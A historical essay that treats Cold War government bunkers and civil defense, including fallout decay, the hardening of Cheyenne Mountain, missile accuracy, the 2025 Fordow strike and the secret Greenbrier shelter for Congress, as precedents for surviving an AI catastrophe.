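# Cold War Government Bunkers and Civil Defense as Precedents for Surviving an AI Catastrophe

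## What Cold War shelters were built to survive

During the Cold War, the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Switzerland built shelters to carry people through a nuclear war. Some were command centers inside mountains, with blast doors and their own power plants, but far more were basements. No nuclear attack ever tested them. Still, they are probably the largest attempt to prepare for life after a catastrophe, and people who worry about a catastrophe from advanced AI have reason to ask how much of that preparation would carry over. This depends more on the shelters' design assumptions than on the thickness of their concrete. Design assumptions are the conditions, about the threat or the world afterwards, that must hold for a shelter to work.

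The programs had two aims, continuity of government and civil defense. Continuity of government meant using plans, sites and legal arrangements to keep a national government working after an attack destroyed its capital or killed its leaders. Civil defense meant protecting the general population through measures such as shelters, warning and evacuation. *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era* (Roberts, 2014) describes American civil defense from the Second World War through the 1970s as preparation for attack by airplanes and missiles, though the same drills and agencies were also used for floods, fires and hurricanes. Roberts notes that most scholars have studied where civil defense fell short as protection against attack.

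These aims call for very different buildings. A government bunker has to work in the first minutes of an attack, because the people inside have orders to give, and an enemy who knows where it is will aim a warhead at it. Planners therefore wanted it to be strong, well connected and secret. Civilian shelters, such as basements, are not targets themselves. They have to shield their occupants and supply them with air and water until it is safe to leave. They also have to be cheap enough to build by the thousand, and the government has to tell the public where they are.

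### From hours of warning to minutes

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and President Truman signed the Federal Civil Defense Act in January 1951. The threat then was propeller-driven bombers carrying fission bombs of some tens of kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). They needed many hours to reach an American city, and radar could detect them hours before they arrived. That left time to sound sirens, evacuate people, and drive the president to a bunker.

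Hydrogen bombs increased the scale of destruction that planners had to prepare for. The United States tested a device of about 10 megatons in November 1952, and the Soviet Union conducted its own thermonuclear test in August 1953. On March 1, 1954, the American Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific released 15 megatons, far more than its designers had predicted. Its radioactive fallout sickened islanders roughly a hundred miles away and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. After Bravo, planners also had to consider the danger of fallout to people beyond the reach of the blast.

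Ballistic missiles shortened the time available to evacuate or reach a shelter. In August 1957 the Soviet Union flew the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik into orbit. Such a missile travels between the Soviet Union and the United States in about half an hour. The early-warning radars that the United States set up in Greenland, Alaska and England in the early 1960s could give perhaps 15 minutes' notice, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast might allow less. That is too little time to evacuate a city or for a cabinet to drive to a bunker an hour away.

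Public interest in shelters peaked with the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in October 1962. In the United States, it fell after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and returned for a while when superpower relations worsened around 1980. The dissolution of the Soviet Union in December 1991 ended the Cold War.

### Blast, fallout and the electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion drives a front of compressed air outward, with a violent wind behind it. Engineers measure the front by its overpressure, the air pressure above normal, in pounds per square inch (psi). Ordinary air pressure at sea level is 14.7 psi, and an extra 5 psi puts almost 29 tons on a wall ten feet long and eight feet high, enough to wreck an ordinary house. Overpressure is also the usual measure of hardening, which means building a site to withstand a stated level of blast, shock, radiation or electromagnetic pulse.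 Blast passes in seconds, and the distance at which a given overpressure occurs rises with the cube root of the bomb's yield, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful reaches only ten times as far. Most people in a large country can count on distance to protect them from blast.

Distance protects them much less from fallout, the radioactive particles that settle after the explosion. When a weapon bursts on or near the ground, the rising fireball sucks up soil. As the fireball cools, the vaporized bomb condenses on the grains, and the wind carries them away. Glasstone and Dolan (1977), in *Residual Nuclear Radiation and Fallout*, a chapter of the US government handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguish early fallout, which lands within 24 hours and is an immediate danger to life, from finer dust that stays up longer and loses most of its radioactivity before it lands. A kiloton of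 fission leaves only about two ounces of fission products, but spreading them evenly over one square mile of smooth ground would give a dose rate of about 2,900 rads an hour, one hour after the explosion. The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and about 450 rads received within a few days kills about half of people who get no medical care. Because real ground is rough and fallout lands unevenly, the dose rate is usually lower far downwind and much higher near the explosion.

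An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of energy that does almost no direct harm to people but can disable electrical equipment. It spreads widest from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere. Gamma rays from the weapon travel down until the air thickens, some 12 to 25 miles up, where they knock electrons off air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these fast electrons, which makes them radiate. They radiate nearly in step, so the energy reaches the ground as one sharp pulse that builds up in billionths of a second. The pulse covers everything in line of sight of the explosion, which for a burst 250 miles up is a circle with a radius of almost 1,400 miles. Wires and antennas collect the energy and feed it into connected equipment. A slower disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field follows and drives currents through long power lines. In July 1962, an American test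 called Starfish Prime, about 250 miles above the Pacific, knocked out streetlights in Hawaii some 900 miles away. A family sheltering in a basement would lose their radio and mains power. Engineers shielded the equipment in command posts because a post is useless if it can't reach its forces.

### How long to stay inside

Of these hazards it was fallout that set the shelter stay, the time for which a shelter's designers plan and stock it to keep people inside. Fission produces more than 300 different isotopes of 36 elements, and each decays at its own pace. The short-lived ones go first and leave the slower ones behind, so the mixture fades very fast at the beginning and ever more slowly afterwards. A power law fits this well:

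$$R(t) = R_1\,t^{-1.2}$$

Here $t$ is the number of hours since the explosion and $R_1$ is the dose rate at one hour. Since $7^{1.2}$ is about 10.3, the dose rate falls to about a tenth each time $t$ grows sevenfold.

If the radiation rate one hour after the explosion is 1,000 roentgens an hour, it falls to 100 at 7 hours, 10 at 49 hours, and about 1 at 343 hours, a little over two weeks. Civil defense manuals used roentgens, which measure the ionization that gamma rays cause in air. One roentgen of gamma rays gives a body roughly one rad, so the two units are interchangeable here. *Radiological Dose Assessments*, a later scientific review, works the same example in rads and calls the rule approximate and conservative.

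The formula also runs backwards. The time until the rate drops to some tolerable level $r$ is

$$t = \left(\frac{R_1}{r}\right)^{1/1.2}$$

which for 1,000 roentgens an hour and a tolerance of 1 comes to 316 hours, or 13 days. With a tenth of the fallout the wait is two days. With ten times as much it is three months. So the two weeks for which American officials stocked public shelters are not a constant of nature; they match heavy fallout, a modest tolerance and no very bad luck with the wind.

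What harms people, though, is the total dose more than the rate. To get it, integrate the rate from the time $a$ when exposure starts to the time $b$ when it ends:

$$D = \int_a^b R_1\,t^{-1.2}\,dt = 5R_1\left(a^{-0.2}-b^{-0.2}\right)$$

Someone who stood in the open from the first hour to the end of the second week would receive about 3,400 roentgens of radiation, several times a lethal dose. About 2,350 of those would come in the first day, which is a strong reason to get under cover quickly. A shelter that lets in 1 percent of the radiation would reduce the two-week total to 34 roentgens.

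For someone who leaves the shelter after two weeks ($a$ = 336 hours) and remains exposed indefinitely, the formula gives about 1,560 roentgens still to come, nearly a third of the total since the first hour. That is too high, because the sevenfold rule becomes unreliable over this period. According to Glasstone and Dolan, the rule is accurate to within about 25 percent up to roughly two weeks, and to within a factor of two up to roughly six months. After that, fallout fades much faster than the rule predicts, and some 930 of the 1,560 roentgens lie beyond the six-month mark. Glasstone and Dolan base their own totals on a calculated decay curve instead. They put the lifetime dose, counted from one minute after the explosion, at 9.3 times the one-hour rate, or 9,300 rads here. Interpolating between their figures gives about 8 percent of that dose still to come after two weeks, which is between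 700 and 800 rads, about half of what the formula gives.

| Hours after the explosion | Dose rate by the power law | Dose rate in Glasstone and Dolan | Percent of lifetime dose already past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 55 |
| 6 | 116 | 100 | 71 |
| 24 | 22 | 23 | 80 |
| 48 | 9.6 | 10 | 83 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 88 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 95 |

The last column overstates how much the first hour matters, since in most places the fallout has not yet landed by then. In an example from Glasstone and Dolan, all the fallout arrives six hours after the explosion. An unprotected person then receives nine times the arrival-hour dose within one day, twelve times within two days and sixteen times within five. The dose builds up over a longer period, but the first day is still the worst.

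In the example above, the radiation left after two weeks is still high. A person who left the shelter then and stayed outside would receive around 120 roentgens in the first week outside and 320 in the first 30 days. The body repairs part of the damage when a dose comes slowly, but nobody would rely on that. After two weeks in a place with fallout this heavy, people could go outside for a few hours at a time or move quickly to less contaminated ground. Where the fallout was a hundredth as heavy, they could have left the shelter for good long before then.

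These calculations cover only gamma rays from outside the body, not radioactive material that people breathe, eat or drink. Glasstone and Dolan single out radioactive iodine, which reaches people through the milk of cows that graze on contaminated pasture. The calculations also assume a fixed quantity of fallout, so they do not hold while particles are still coming down or after a further explosion upwind. Glasstone and Dolan therefore recommend the rule for illustration and some planning purposes, and insist on repeated measurements in a real emergency.

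### What the two weeks took for granted

Every shelter in the programs that followed inherited some version of this calculation, along with the conditions that make it work.

One of these is a short attack. The formula measures time from the explosion, so a second explosion on the tenth day would restart the count for the new fallout, with most of the food already gone. Planners had decent grounds for expecting a short war, since a missile can be used only once and each side had reason to fire before its missiles were destroyed on the ground. Not all planners relied on this, and President Carter's directive PD-59, of July 1980, called for forces and communications that could last through a prolonged nuclear war. But those preparations were for commanders. A basement with two weeks of supplies could not protect people from an enemy who kept attacking, let alone one who came looking for them.

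The calculation also needs a danger that fades by itself. Fallout's radioactivity decays on its own, so survivors who stay where they are do not have to defeat it, negotiate with it or even understand it. This is the best-founded of the assumptions because it rests on physics, but it has exceptions. Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* describes hot spots, contaminated with long-lived strontium-90 and cesium-137, that survivors could not enter, and says this lingering radiation could gravely threaten them for as long as one to five years. Nuclear power stations are another exception. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* points out that a reactor core holds a great deal of radioactive material that decays more slowly than weapon fallout. The sevenfold rule would therefore be a poor guide downwind of a plant that a warhead had hit.

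Cold War shelters also depended on part of the outside world surviving. They stored food but didn't produce it, so once supplies ran out, the occupants would need farms, wells, fuel and hospitals that had survived elsewhere. Civil defense planners could point to large areas that warheads were unlikely to hit. Continuity of government depends even more on this assumption, because a president who survives in a bunker still needs troops who answer the radio, officials who can carry out orders, and a population that accepts the president's authority.

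## Cheyenne Mountain and the improvement in missile accuracy

Cheyenne Mountain, near Colorado Springs, contains the best-known bunker of the Cold War. The United States dug it for the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian command that watched for Soviet bombers and, later, missiles. The project was public from the start, when two generals set off ceremonial dynamite charges, and newspapers described the layout. Because its location was known, the complex had only its hardening to protect it, and the designers based that hardening on an assumption about how far from their target Soviet warheads would land.

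### Tunnels, springs and blast doors

*The storied history of Cheyenne Mountain* (Laslie, 2020) traces the project to January 1956, when General Earle Partridge, who commanded American air defenses, told his staff to plan an underground operations center. His existing center was above ground at an air base near the mountain, and he thought it was vulnerable to sabotage as well as attack. By 1958 Partridge wanted a site that was far from other prime targets and could keep working after a thermonuclear explosion. A study by the research institute RAND pointed to the granite around Colorado Springs.

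Flashbak's *Inside NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain Combat Center, c.1966* reproduces the planners' requirements. The site needed a "near 100 per cent" probability of continuing to function against multi-megaton weapons, independent water and power, and protection from fallout and from chemical and biological attack. It also had to be within ten minutes' travel of headquarters, which allowed plenty of time in a bomber attack but left little once missiles cut the warning to about 15 minutes.

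Excavation began on May 18, 1961. Miners used smooth-wall blasting, then a new technique, in which controlled charges leave the remaining rock as sound as possible. They needed 367 days and nearly 1.5 million pounds of explosives, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen operate America's fortress*. A geological fault in the ceiling of one intersection then held up the work until May 1964, while contractors braced it with a concrete dome at a cost of about $2.7 million. NORAD moved its operations into the complex on April 20, 1966, and the complex became fully operational on February 6, 1967.

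The main tunnel runs nearly a mile through the mountain and is open at both ends. The doors to the chambers are in its side wall, about a third of a mile from the north entrance according to C&E Museum's *Pinetree Line Miscellaneous*. A blast wave entering one end would sweep past the doors and out the other end instead of building up against them. There are two sets of doors, one behind the other. Each door weighs 25 tons, is 3.5 feet thick, and closes in 40 seconds according to Roughton's *Beyond the Blast Doors*. If the motors fail, the staff can crank the doors shut by hand. Valves in the air ducts close automatically when a blast arrives.

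Even with the air blast shut out, a nearby explosion would jolt the rock hard enough to wreck equipment and injure people. The 15 steel buildings inside therefore stand on more than 1,300 steel springs, 18 inches from the rock walls, and flexible connections link the buildings. The granite above them is 1,800 feet thick according to Air Force Magazine (2016), or 2,000 feet according to Roughton.

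Military Wiki's *Cheyenne Mountain nuclear bunker* lists six 1,750-kilowatt diesel generators, 500,000 gallons of fuel, and reservoirs that hold 1.8 million gallons of drinking water and several million more for cooling and other uses. At full load, the generators would burn that fuel in roughly four weeks. This is consistent with a history of Cold War bunkers, quoted by Military Wiki, according to which the complex had enough power, food and water for thirty days.

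Planners had estimated the cost, with equipment, at $66 million. NORAD's *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* (2013) gives the final figure as $142.4 million, for 5.1 acres of space and 693,000 tons of excavated granite. Keeping the electronics up to date cost far more than the digging. The Gazette, the Colorado Springs newspaper, reported that a technology upgrade begun in 1982 ended in 1998, 11 years late and at twice its estimate of $968 million. Another, begun in 2001, had reached $707 million by 2006, 51 percent over its first estimate. A command post's computers must work with the rest of the military's, and they go out of date every few years.

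### What it was meant to withstand

Published accounts disagree about how strong a nuclear attack the Cheyenne Mountain complex was designed to survive. History of Information's *The Origins of NORAD* gives three versions. The first plan called for a 70 percent chance that the complex would still work after a five-megaton explosion three miles away. The builders then aimed for it to survive a multimegaton explosion within 1.5 nautical miles. Most popular accounts repeat the third version, a 30-megaton explosion within one nautical mile. A 2020 copy of Wikipedia's *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* gave nearly the same figure, tagged "citation needed". Roughton, writing for an Air Force magazine, makes the strongest claim, that the military built the complex to withstand a direct nuclear attack.

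The best-documented figure comes from a 1966 NORAD historical paper, which Military Wiki cites secondhand through an Air Force history. The paper describes a center able to withstand weapons of up to 30 megatons at a point where the overpressure on the mountain's surface reaches 600 psi. It gives no distance, but a standard approximation for a 30-megaton surface explosion puts 600 psi at about 0.95 nautical miles, so the popular figure looks like the same requirement expressed as a distance. The first plan, for five megatons at three miles, was far weaker. The same approximation gives only about 10 psi, far less than a warhead aimed at the mountain might produce.

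Only Roughton's figure is for a direct hit. The others are for a near miss, which was reasonable to plan for in 1958. Intercontinental missiles were new, and nobody expected one to land within a few hundred yards of its target after a flight of 5,000 miles.

### Why accuracy matters more than yield

Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of its warheads land. Suppose that the misses scatter equally in all directions and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ along each axis. The chance that a warhead lands within a distance $r$ of the target is then

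$$P(r) = 1 - e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$$

By definition this chance is one half when $r$ equals the CEP, so $e^{-\mathrm{CEP}^2/2\sigma^2} = 0.5$. Substituting that into the first formula removes $\sigma$. If the warhead destroys the target whenever it lands within a lethal radius $L$, and never otherwise, the probability of a kill is

$$P_k = 1 - 0.5^{(L/\mathrm{CEP})^2}$$

At high pressures the cube-root rule for blast applies to the hardness of the target $H$, the overpressure it can just withstand, as well as to the yield $Y$. The lethal radius then follows roughly

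$$L \propto \left(\frac{Y}{H}\right)^{1/3}$$

If a warhead has a lethal radius of 0.5 nautical miles, its chance of destroying the target is 16 percent with a CEP of 1 nautical mile, 50 percent with a CEP of 0.5, and 94 percent with a CEP of 0.25. With a CEP of 1 nautical mile, an attacker could reach 94 percent only by firing 16 warheads or by building one with 64 times the yield.

The same cube-root relationship applies to hardening, so a defender would have to make a target 64 times as hard to cancel a fourfold improvement in accuracy. A site built to withstand 600 psi would have to withstand almost 40,000 psi.

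Applying the formula to Cheyenne Mountain requires rough published estimates of Soviet missiles and the assumption that the site fails just beyond its design standard, a 30-megaton explosion one nautical mile away.

| Soviet missile (NATO name) | On duty from | Yield per warhead, megatons | CEP, nautical miles | Lethal radius, nautical miles | Chance per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-16 (SS-7) | 1961 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 9% |
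| R-36 (SS-9) | 1966 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 88% |
| R-36M, ten-warhead version (SS-18 Mod 4) | 1979 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 90% |

On these numbers, the mountain offered good protection against the R-16, the missile the Soviet Union had when digging began, but poor protection against the R-36, which entered service as the complex opened. The R-36 was both more powerful and more accurate, but its accuracy contributed more to the increased threat. An R-16 with a 20-megaton warhead would have had a 21 percent chance of success, while one with its own five-megaton warhead and the R-36's accuracy would have had a 57 percent chance. By 1979, a warhead with a fortieth of the R-36's yield could do about as well, and each missile carried ten.

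The results are sensitive to the estimates. If the R-36's CEP was 0.7 nautical miles, its chance drops to about 66 percent. Some estimates put the ten-warhead missile's CEP as high as 0.2 nautical miles, which would give 68 percent. Engineers leave a margin, so the complex may have been harder than its specification, but doubling its hardness would only lower the last figure in the table from 90 percent to 77.

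The formula also assumes that the warhead arrives and explodes. If one missile in five fails, a 94 percent chance falls to 75 percent, and the attacker needs two missiles to bring it back to 94 percent. Estimates of reliability are also uncertain. Hayes (2026), in *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, argues that the methods of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, may give its commanders false confidence that nuclear strikes will go as planned. Soviet planners had the same problem and could not test a salvo against a real mountain.

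The Gazette wrote that when the center opened in 1966, the Soviet Union was developing missiles with several warheads that could leave a crater where the mountain had stood. That exaggerates what any one warhead could do. Even a 25-megaton explosion on hard rock would dig a crater only hundreds of feet deep, and the chambers are at least 1,800 feet down. But an attacker would not need to reach the chambers, because the tunnel mouths, air intakes and cables are all much nearer the surface. In its early years the complex reached the national military network over two radio links and four ground lines, and if those were cut, staff who survived behind blocked tunnels could not have warned anyone.

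### A warning post that expected to be hit

Doubts about fixed bunkers arose before the Cheyenne Mountain bunker was finished. In the early 1960s planners proposed a command center 3,500 feet under Washington. It was meant to survive multiple direct hits from 300-megaton weapons, according to Atomic Skies (2012), but the government never built it. Open debate about the vulnerability of command posts began in the 1980s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that the American command system was much more vulnerable than the forces it controlled.

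People who worked in the mountain drew a similar conclusion about their own prospects. William Astore, a retired Air Force officer who had served there, recalled in *Leaving Cheyenne Mountain* (2008) that the complex was sure to be among the first Soviet targets, with perhaps a dozen or more warheads aimed at it. He described the job as detecting the attack and helping coordinate the retaliation before those warheads landed, with no part of it concerned with surviving afterwards.

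The best argument for the site is that its staff could report a Soviet missile attack and follow it for most of its half-hour flight. Submarines off the coast could have struck sooner, but their missiles in the 1960s and 1970s had CEPs of about half a nautical mile or more and warheads of around one megaton. Each warhead would have had a 25 percent chance or less of destroying a site as hard as Cheyenne Mountain, while almost any of them would have destroyed an above-ground headquarters. Hardening therefore pushed the attacker towards land-based missiles, which were accurate enough but took longer to arrive, giving the staff the time they needed to send a warning.

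The other part of the defense, that the mountain used up Soviet warheads, was weaker. The Soviet Union deployed 308 heavy missiles of the R-36M family, enough to carry about 3,000 warheads. It could easily spare a dozen warheads to destroy the center that collected American warning data.

The two most serious known failures at Cheyenne Mountain during the Cold War came from its computers. Laslie recounts that in November 1979, a test scenario of a missile attack reached the center's operational side, which passed it on to other national command centers as real. NORAD took about eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip sent out false missile data again. False warnings from such a bunker can do great harm, and the granite around it does not prevent them.

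### From command center to backup

In July 2006 Admiral Timothy Keating, then NORAD's commander, announced that its command center would move from the mountain to the headquarters building at nearby Peterson Air Force Base. There it would share a room with the command center of US Northern Command, which the Pentagon had created after the September 11 attacks to defend the homeland. Behar (2018) gives lack of space inside the mountain as a reason for the move. In May 2008 the center inside the mountain officially became the alternate command center.

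The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in May 2007 that the Pentagon had not determined the full costs or security implications of the move. NORAD officials defended the move by citing better coordination. They told The Washington Times (2010) that when a thief flew a small plane from Canada into the United States in April 2009, the joint center worked with the Canadian police and the FBI at the same time. Handling a stolen plane depends much more on having the right people in one room than on being protected by 1,800 feet of rock, and the military had decided to organize its daily operations around threats of that kind.

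The Cheyenne Mountain complex stayed open. NORAD and Northern Command use less than 30 percent of its floor space and account for about 5 percent of the people there on a normal day, but they train and qualify crews in it. According to 19FortyFive, they would transfer command there if an attack, a cyber disruption or electromagnetic interference disabled Peterson. More than a dozen defense agencies are tenants, and in 2015 commanders were moving some equipment back inside because the rock shields it from an electromagnetic pulse. When Air Force Magazine visited for the fiftieth anniversary, between 350 and 580 people worked there at any one time, and an official called the space full. The blast doors had last closed for a real threat on September 11, 2001.

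As a backup, Cheyenne Mountain has less to withstand than it would as a primary site. It has to survive whatever disables Peterson, and most of the likely causes, such as a fire, a sabotaged power supply or a small attack, are far weaker than a salvo aimed at the mountain. The mountain is still vulnerable to a large nuclear attack, because both sites are at fixed, publicly known locations and an enemy could target both.

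### Depth against precision at Fordow

Militaries in other countries have kept building underground. The National Academies' *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) reported a Pentagon estimate of 10,000 hard or deeply buried targets on the territory of potential adversaries, a few of them 500 to 700 meters down in granite or limestone. Cheyenne Mountain, at about 550 meters, would be among the deepest. The study examined nuclear weapons that bury themselves before exploding, so that more of their energy goes into the ground. It calculated their effects assuming that every weapon reached the right depth and exploded, although the National Academies acknowledged that such a weapon has to survive a much rougher impact than one that explodes at the surface.

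On June 22, 2025, the United States bombed Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant near Qom that lies under an estimated 80 to 90 meters of mountain. B-2 bombers dropped 12 GBU-57s, which are conventional guided bombs weighing 30,000 pounds each. The usual published figure for their penetration is about 60 meters, and less in hard rock, so the United States could not rely on a single bomb to reach the plant's underground halls.

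The attackers bombed the plant through its ventilation shafts. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said four days later that the crews had aimed six bombs at each of two shafts, which Iran had tried to cover with concrete just before the attack. At each shaft, the first bomb removed the cap, the next four went down the opening, and the sixth was a spare. Caine added that two officers at a Pentagon agency had studied Fordow for some 15 years.

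The extent of the damage remained in dispute through 2025. In an early assessment that news organizations obtained within days, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes on Fordow and two other sites had set Iran's nuclear program back by only months. The director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, responded that the damage was severe and would take years to repair, and in July the Pentagon estimated a delay of up to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, judged that Fordow's centrifuges no longer worked, because machines spinning that fast cannot tolerate strong vibration. But Iran kept his inspectors out of the plant, so all these judgments relied on intelligence, satellite images and inference.

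Fordow is an imperfect test for Cheyenne Mountain. It has about a sixth of the rock cover, its contents were unusually fragile, and Israel had already suppressed Iran's air defenses, so the Americans could choose when to strike. Springs like those under NORAD's buildings are meant to absorb the kind of shock that Grossi described. Still, to the extent the attack succeeded, it did so without any bomb having to break through the full depth of rock, because people underground need air and the shafts that supplied it led down to them. Cheyenne Mountain draws its air mainly through blast valves in its south tunnel. The valves can close against a pressure wave, but the staff cannot keep them closed for long.

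## Raven Rock, Mount Weather and the Greenbrier: how secret sites were hidden and exposed

Cheyenne Mountain's location was public, so its builders relied on granite for protection. Closer to Washington, the government also tried to hide its bunkers, with mixed success. Raven Rock, the military's reserve headquarters in Pennsylvania, was never much of a secret. Officials refused to discuss Mount Weather, the site in Virginia meant for the president, but its location leaked anyway. The Greenbrier, a shelter for Congress beneath a hotel in West Virginia, badly needed secrecy because it could not survive a direct hit, and it stayed out of the national press for thirty years.

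### Raven Rock

The government began planning a protected military headquarters near Washington in 1948 and settled on Raven Rock, a 1,500-foot ridge in southern Pennsylvania. The work was hard to hide. In January 1951 government lawyers filed papers at the county courthouse to take 280 acres from four properties, and bulldozers were already cutting a road. Accidents killed two workers that year, and more than 100 others went on strike in 1952. The tunnel was nicknamed "Harry's Hole", after President Truman. In 1954 a man who owned a woodlot on top of the ridge was suing the United States for a higher price. By then workers had finished three underground buildings, and the site, also called the "Little Pentagon", had cost $35 million.

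Raven Rock became the official alternate to the Pentagon's war room in October 1962. By 1963 engineers had hardened it to withstand about 140 psi, less than a quarter of what Cheyenne Mountain could withstand. By the formula used for Cheyenne Mountain, a single R-16, the Soviet missile of 1961, would have had about a one in five chance of destroying Raven Rock. The R-36 of 1966 would almost certainly have destroyed it.

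Raven Rock's neighbors knew about it from its first weeks, so nobody had to expose it. In July 1990 a local newspaper ran the headline "Underground Pentagon's air conditioning improved". Soviet intelligence officers could have learned about the site from courthouse records or the local newspaper, whether or not they did. In 2007 the Pentagon made it unlawful for anyone on the property to photograph, sketch or map it without permission. Drivers on a public road can still see a building at one of the tunnel entrances when the trees are bare.

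### Mount Weather

Mount Weather is near Berryville, Virginia, in the Blue Ridge Mountains, about 50 miles northwest of Washington. Its staff lived in nearby towns. One staff member, John Londis, was an Army communications and code specialist who later helped run the Greenbrier bunker. He described lodging in Berryville in *The Inside Man* (2013), from the Cold War history website CONELRAD. CONELRAD needed only a 1983 local newspaper item to show that an Army colonel had served at Mount Weather. The item was about his wife's prospects of becoming president of a local organization.

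Officials still would not talk about Mount Weather. According to CONELRAD's *Mount Weather* (2011), a spokesman for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) joked to the investigative reporter Ted Gup in 1991 that he would gladly tell Gup everything but would then have to kill him. Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, later noted that Gup had written about Mount Weather before he turned to the Greenbrier.

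By 1992 the secrecy had become hard to take seriously. The Los Angeles Times article *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker* reported that nobody had disclosed the exact location of the president's bunker in Virginia, but a list below it, "Doomsday Destinations", named Mount Weather as the refuge of the president, the Supreme Court and the Cabinet. Ten years later, when officials were using emergency sites again after the September 11 attacks, the Associated Press article *Gov't Seeks Safety in Secret Locations* (Woodward, 2002) reported that the government still would not give the locations, though plenty of people were sure they knew them.

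Silence still had some value after a site's location became public, because an attacker also needs details of the site itself. The crews who bombed Fordow had to know where the ventilation shafts were, and officials at Mount Weather could keep such details secret long after newspapers had named the mountain. But they could not rely on an enemy overlooking the site altogether, as the Greenbrier's planners did.

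### A bunker for Congress

President Eisenhower wanted Congress to have a refuge. According to notes of a January 1955 meeting, quoted in American Heritage's *Mr. Smith Goes Underground*, he told legislative leaders that he had pursued the idea the year before but had heard that Congress was not interested. This time Congress was interested, and in March 1956 the party leaders of both houses wrote to the president of the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway, which owned the Greenbrier, a luxury resort in White Sulphur Springs, about 250 miles from Washington. Their two-sentence letter told him that the Architect of the Capitol was coming to see him on "matters of vital importance" and asked him to cooperate. According to HistoryNet, it is the only document linking Congress to the bunker. The two sides signed a lease in November 1958.

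The government had also surveyed other candidate sites. In March 2026 a federal panel that hears appeals over classified documents released parts of the survey, with photographs and blueprints, and kept other parts classified. The accompanying notice, National Archives' *ISCAP Appeal 2019-056* (2026), attributes the project to the Cuban Revolution and the Cuban missile crisis. That can't be right, because Eisenhower and the railway were discussing a bunker by 1956, before Fidel Castro took power in January 1959 and before the missile crisis of October 1962.

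Workers began digging around the end of 1958, poured 50,000 tons of concrete, covered the structure with soil and built a new hotel wing on top. They finished in 1962 at a reported cost of $14 million, about a tenth of what Cheyenne Mountain cost. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Greenbrier Bunker* (2018) and several other accounts put the bunker 720 feet underground, which is not credible for a structure built in an open pit. The number is probably the distance it extends into the hillside, which is how American Ancestors' *A Secret Government Hideaway in the Allegheny Mountains* (2022) uses it. The Federation of American Scientists gives a depth of 20 feet. Paul "Fritz" Bugas, who managed the site from the early 1970s until its exposure, said in PBS's *Interview with Paul Fritz Bugas* that between 25 and almost 100 feet of dirt covered the entrance tunnel.

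So little cover could protect against fallout but not against a warhead aimed at the hotel. The usual claim is that the bunker could withstand a nuclear explosion 15 to 30 miles away. That is a modest standard, since even 25 megatons would produce only about 2 psi at 15 miles. The concrete walls and 25-ton blast doors could surely withstand more, though how much more is unclear. If the limit was 50 psi, which is a guess, one R-16 would have had about a 40 percent chance of destroying the bunker, compared with 9 percent for Cheyenne Mountain. An R-36 would almost certainly have destroyed the Greenbrier bunker.

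The Greenbrier bunker had two levels totaling 112,544 square feet, with 18 dormitories of 60 bunks each. That makes 1,080 beds, close to the 1,100 in most accounts and well above the 800 in the Los Angeles Times. Members of Congress would have filled about half of them, and aides and support staff the rest. The cafeteria seated 400, and a psychologist had chosen its floor of small black and white squares to discourage people from lingering over coffee. The bunker also had an operating room, an incinerator that could also cremate the dead, and a television studio where members could have addressed the public in front of a large photograph of the Capitol.

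### Hiding it

In 1957 the Greenbrier announced a new wing, which it did need, with guest rooms, an exhibition hall and two auditoriums. The wing also gave people an explanation for the enormous hole dug for the bunker. The exhibition hall and auditoriums were part of both the hotel and the bunker. Trade associations met in them for thirty years, unaware that in a war the auditoriums would become the House and Senate chambers and the exhibition hall would be an office for congressional staff. A decorator's screen and some wallpaper hid the hinges of the blast door that would have sealed these rooms off from the rest of the hotel.

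The money went to the railway rather than the hotel, because the railway already hauled military freight for the government. The FBI investigated the construction workers, who also had to sign nondisclosure agreements. People still became suspicious. One worker, Randy Wickline, later said a fool would have known that so much concrete was not there to keep off the rain. A contractor who had just installed 110 urinals asked the hotel's manager what he was planning to exhibit. Others wondered why a town of 3,000 needed a 7,000-foot runway. Robert Conte, who became the hotel's historian in 1978 and had not been told the secret, wondered why a three-story building had taken three years to build.

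Most people in the area came to believe that there was a bunker and that it was for the president. In 1959 the Charleston Gazette, a West Virginia newspaper, wrote to the hotel about the rumor. A hotel vice president answered that he knew nothing about a bomb shelter for the president, which was literally true. The error was convenient because employees could deny the rumor without lying.

In Smithsonian magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades*, townspeople gave several reasons for their silence. The Greenbrier was by far the area's biggest employer, and whole families had worked there for generations. Some residents were proud of the secret, and some were too frightened of war to want to know more. One boy, eight or nine years old, told his family at dinner that he had ridden in a new elevator at the building site. His father, who ran the local airport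 and had a security clearance, made him call in his friends for a lecture on never mentioning it again.

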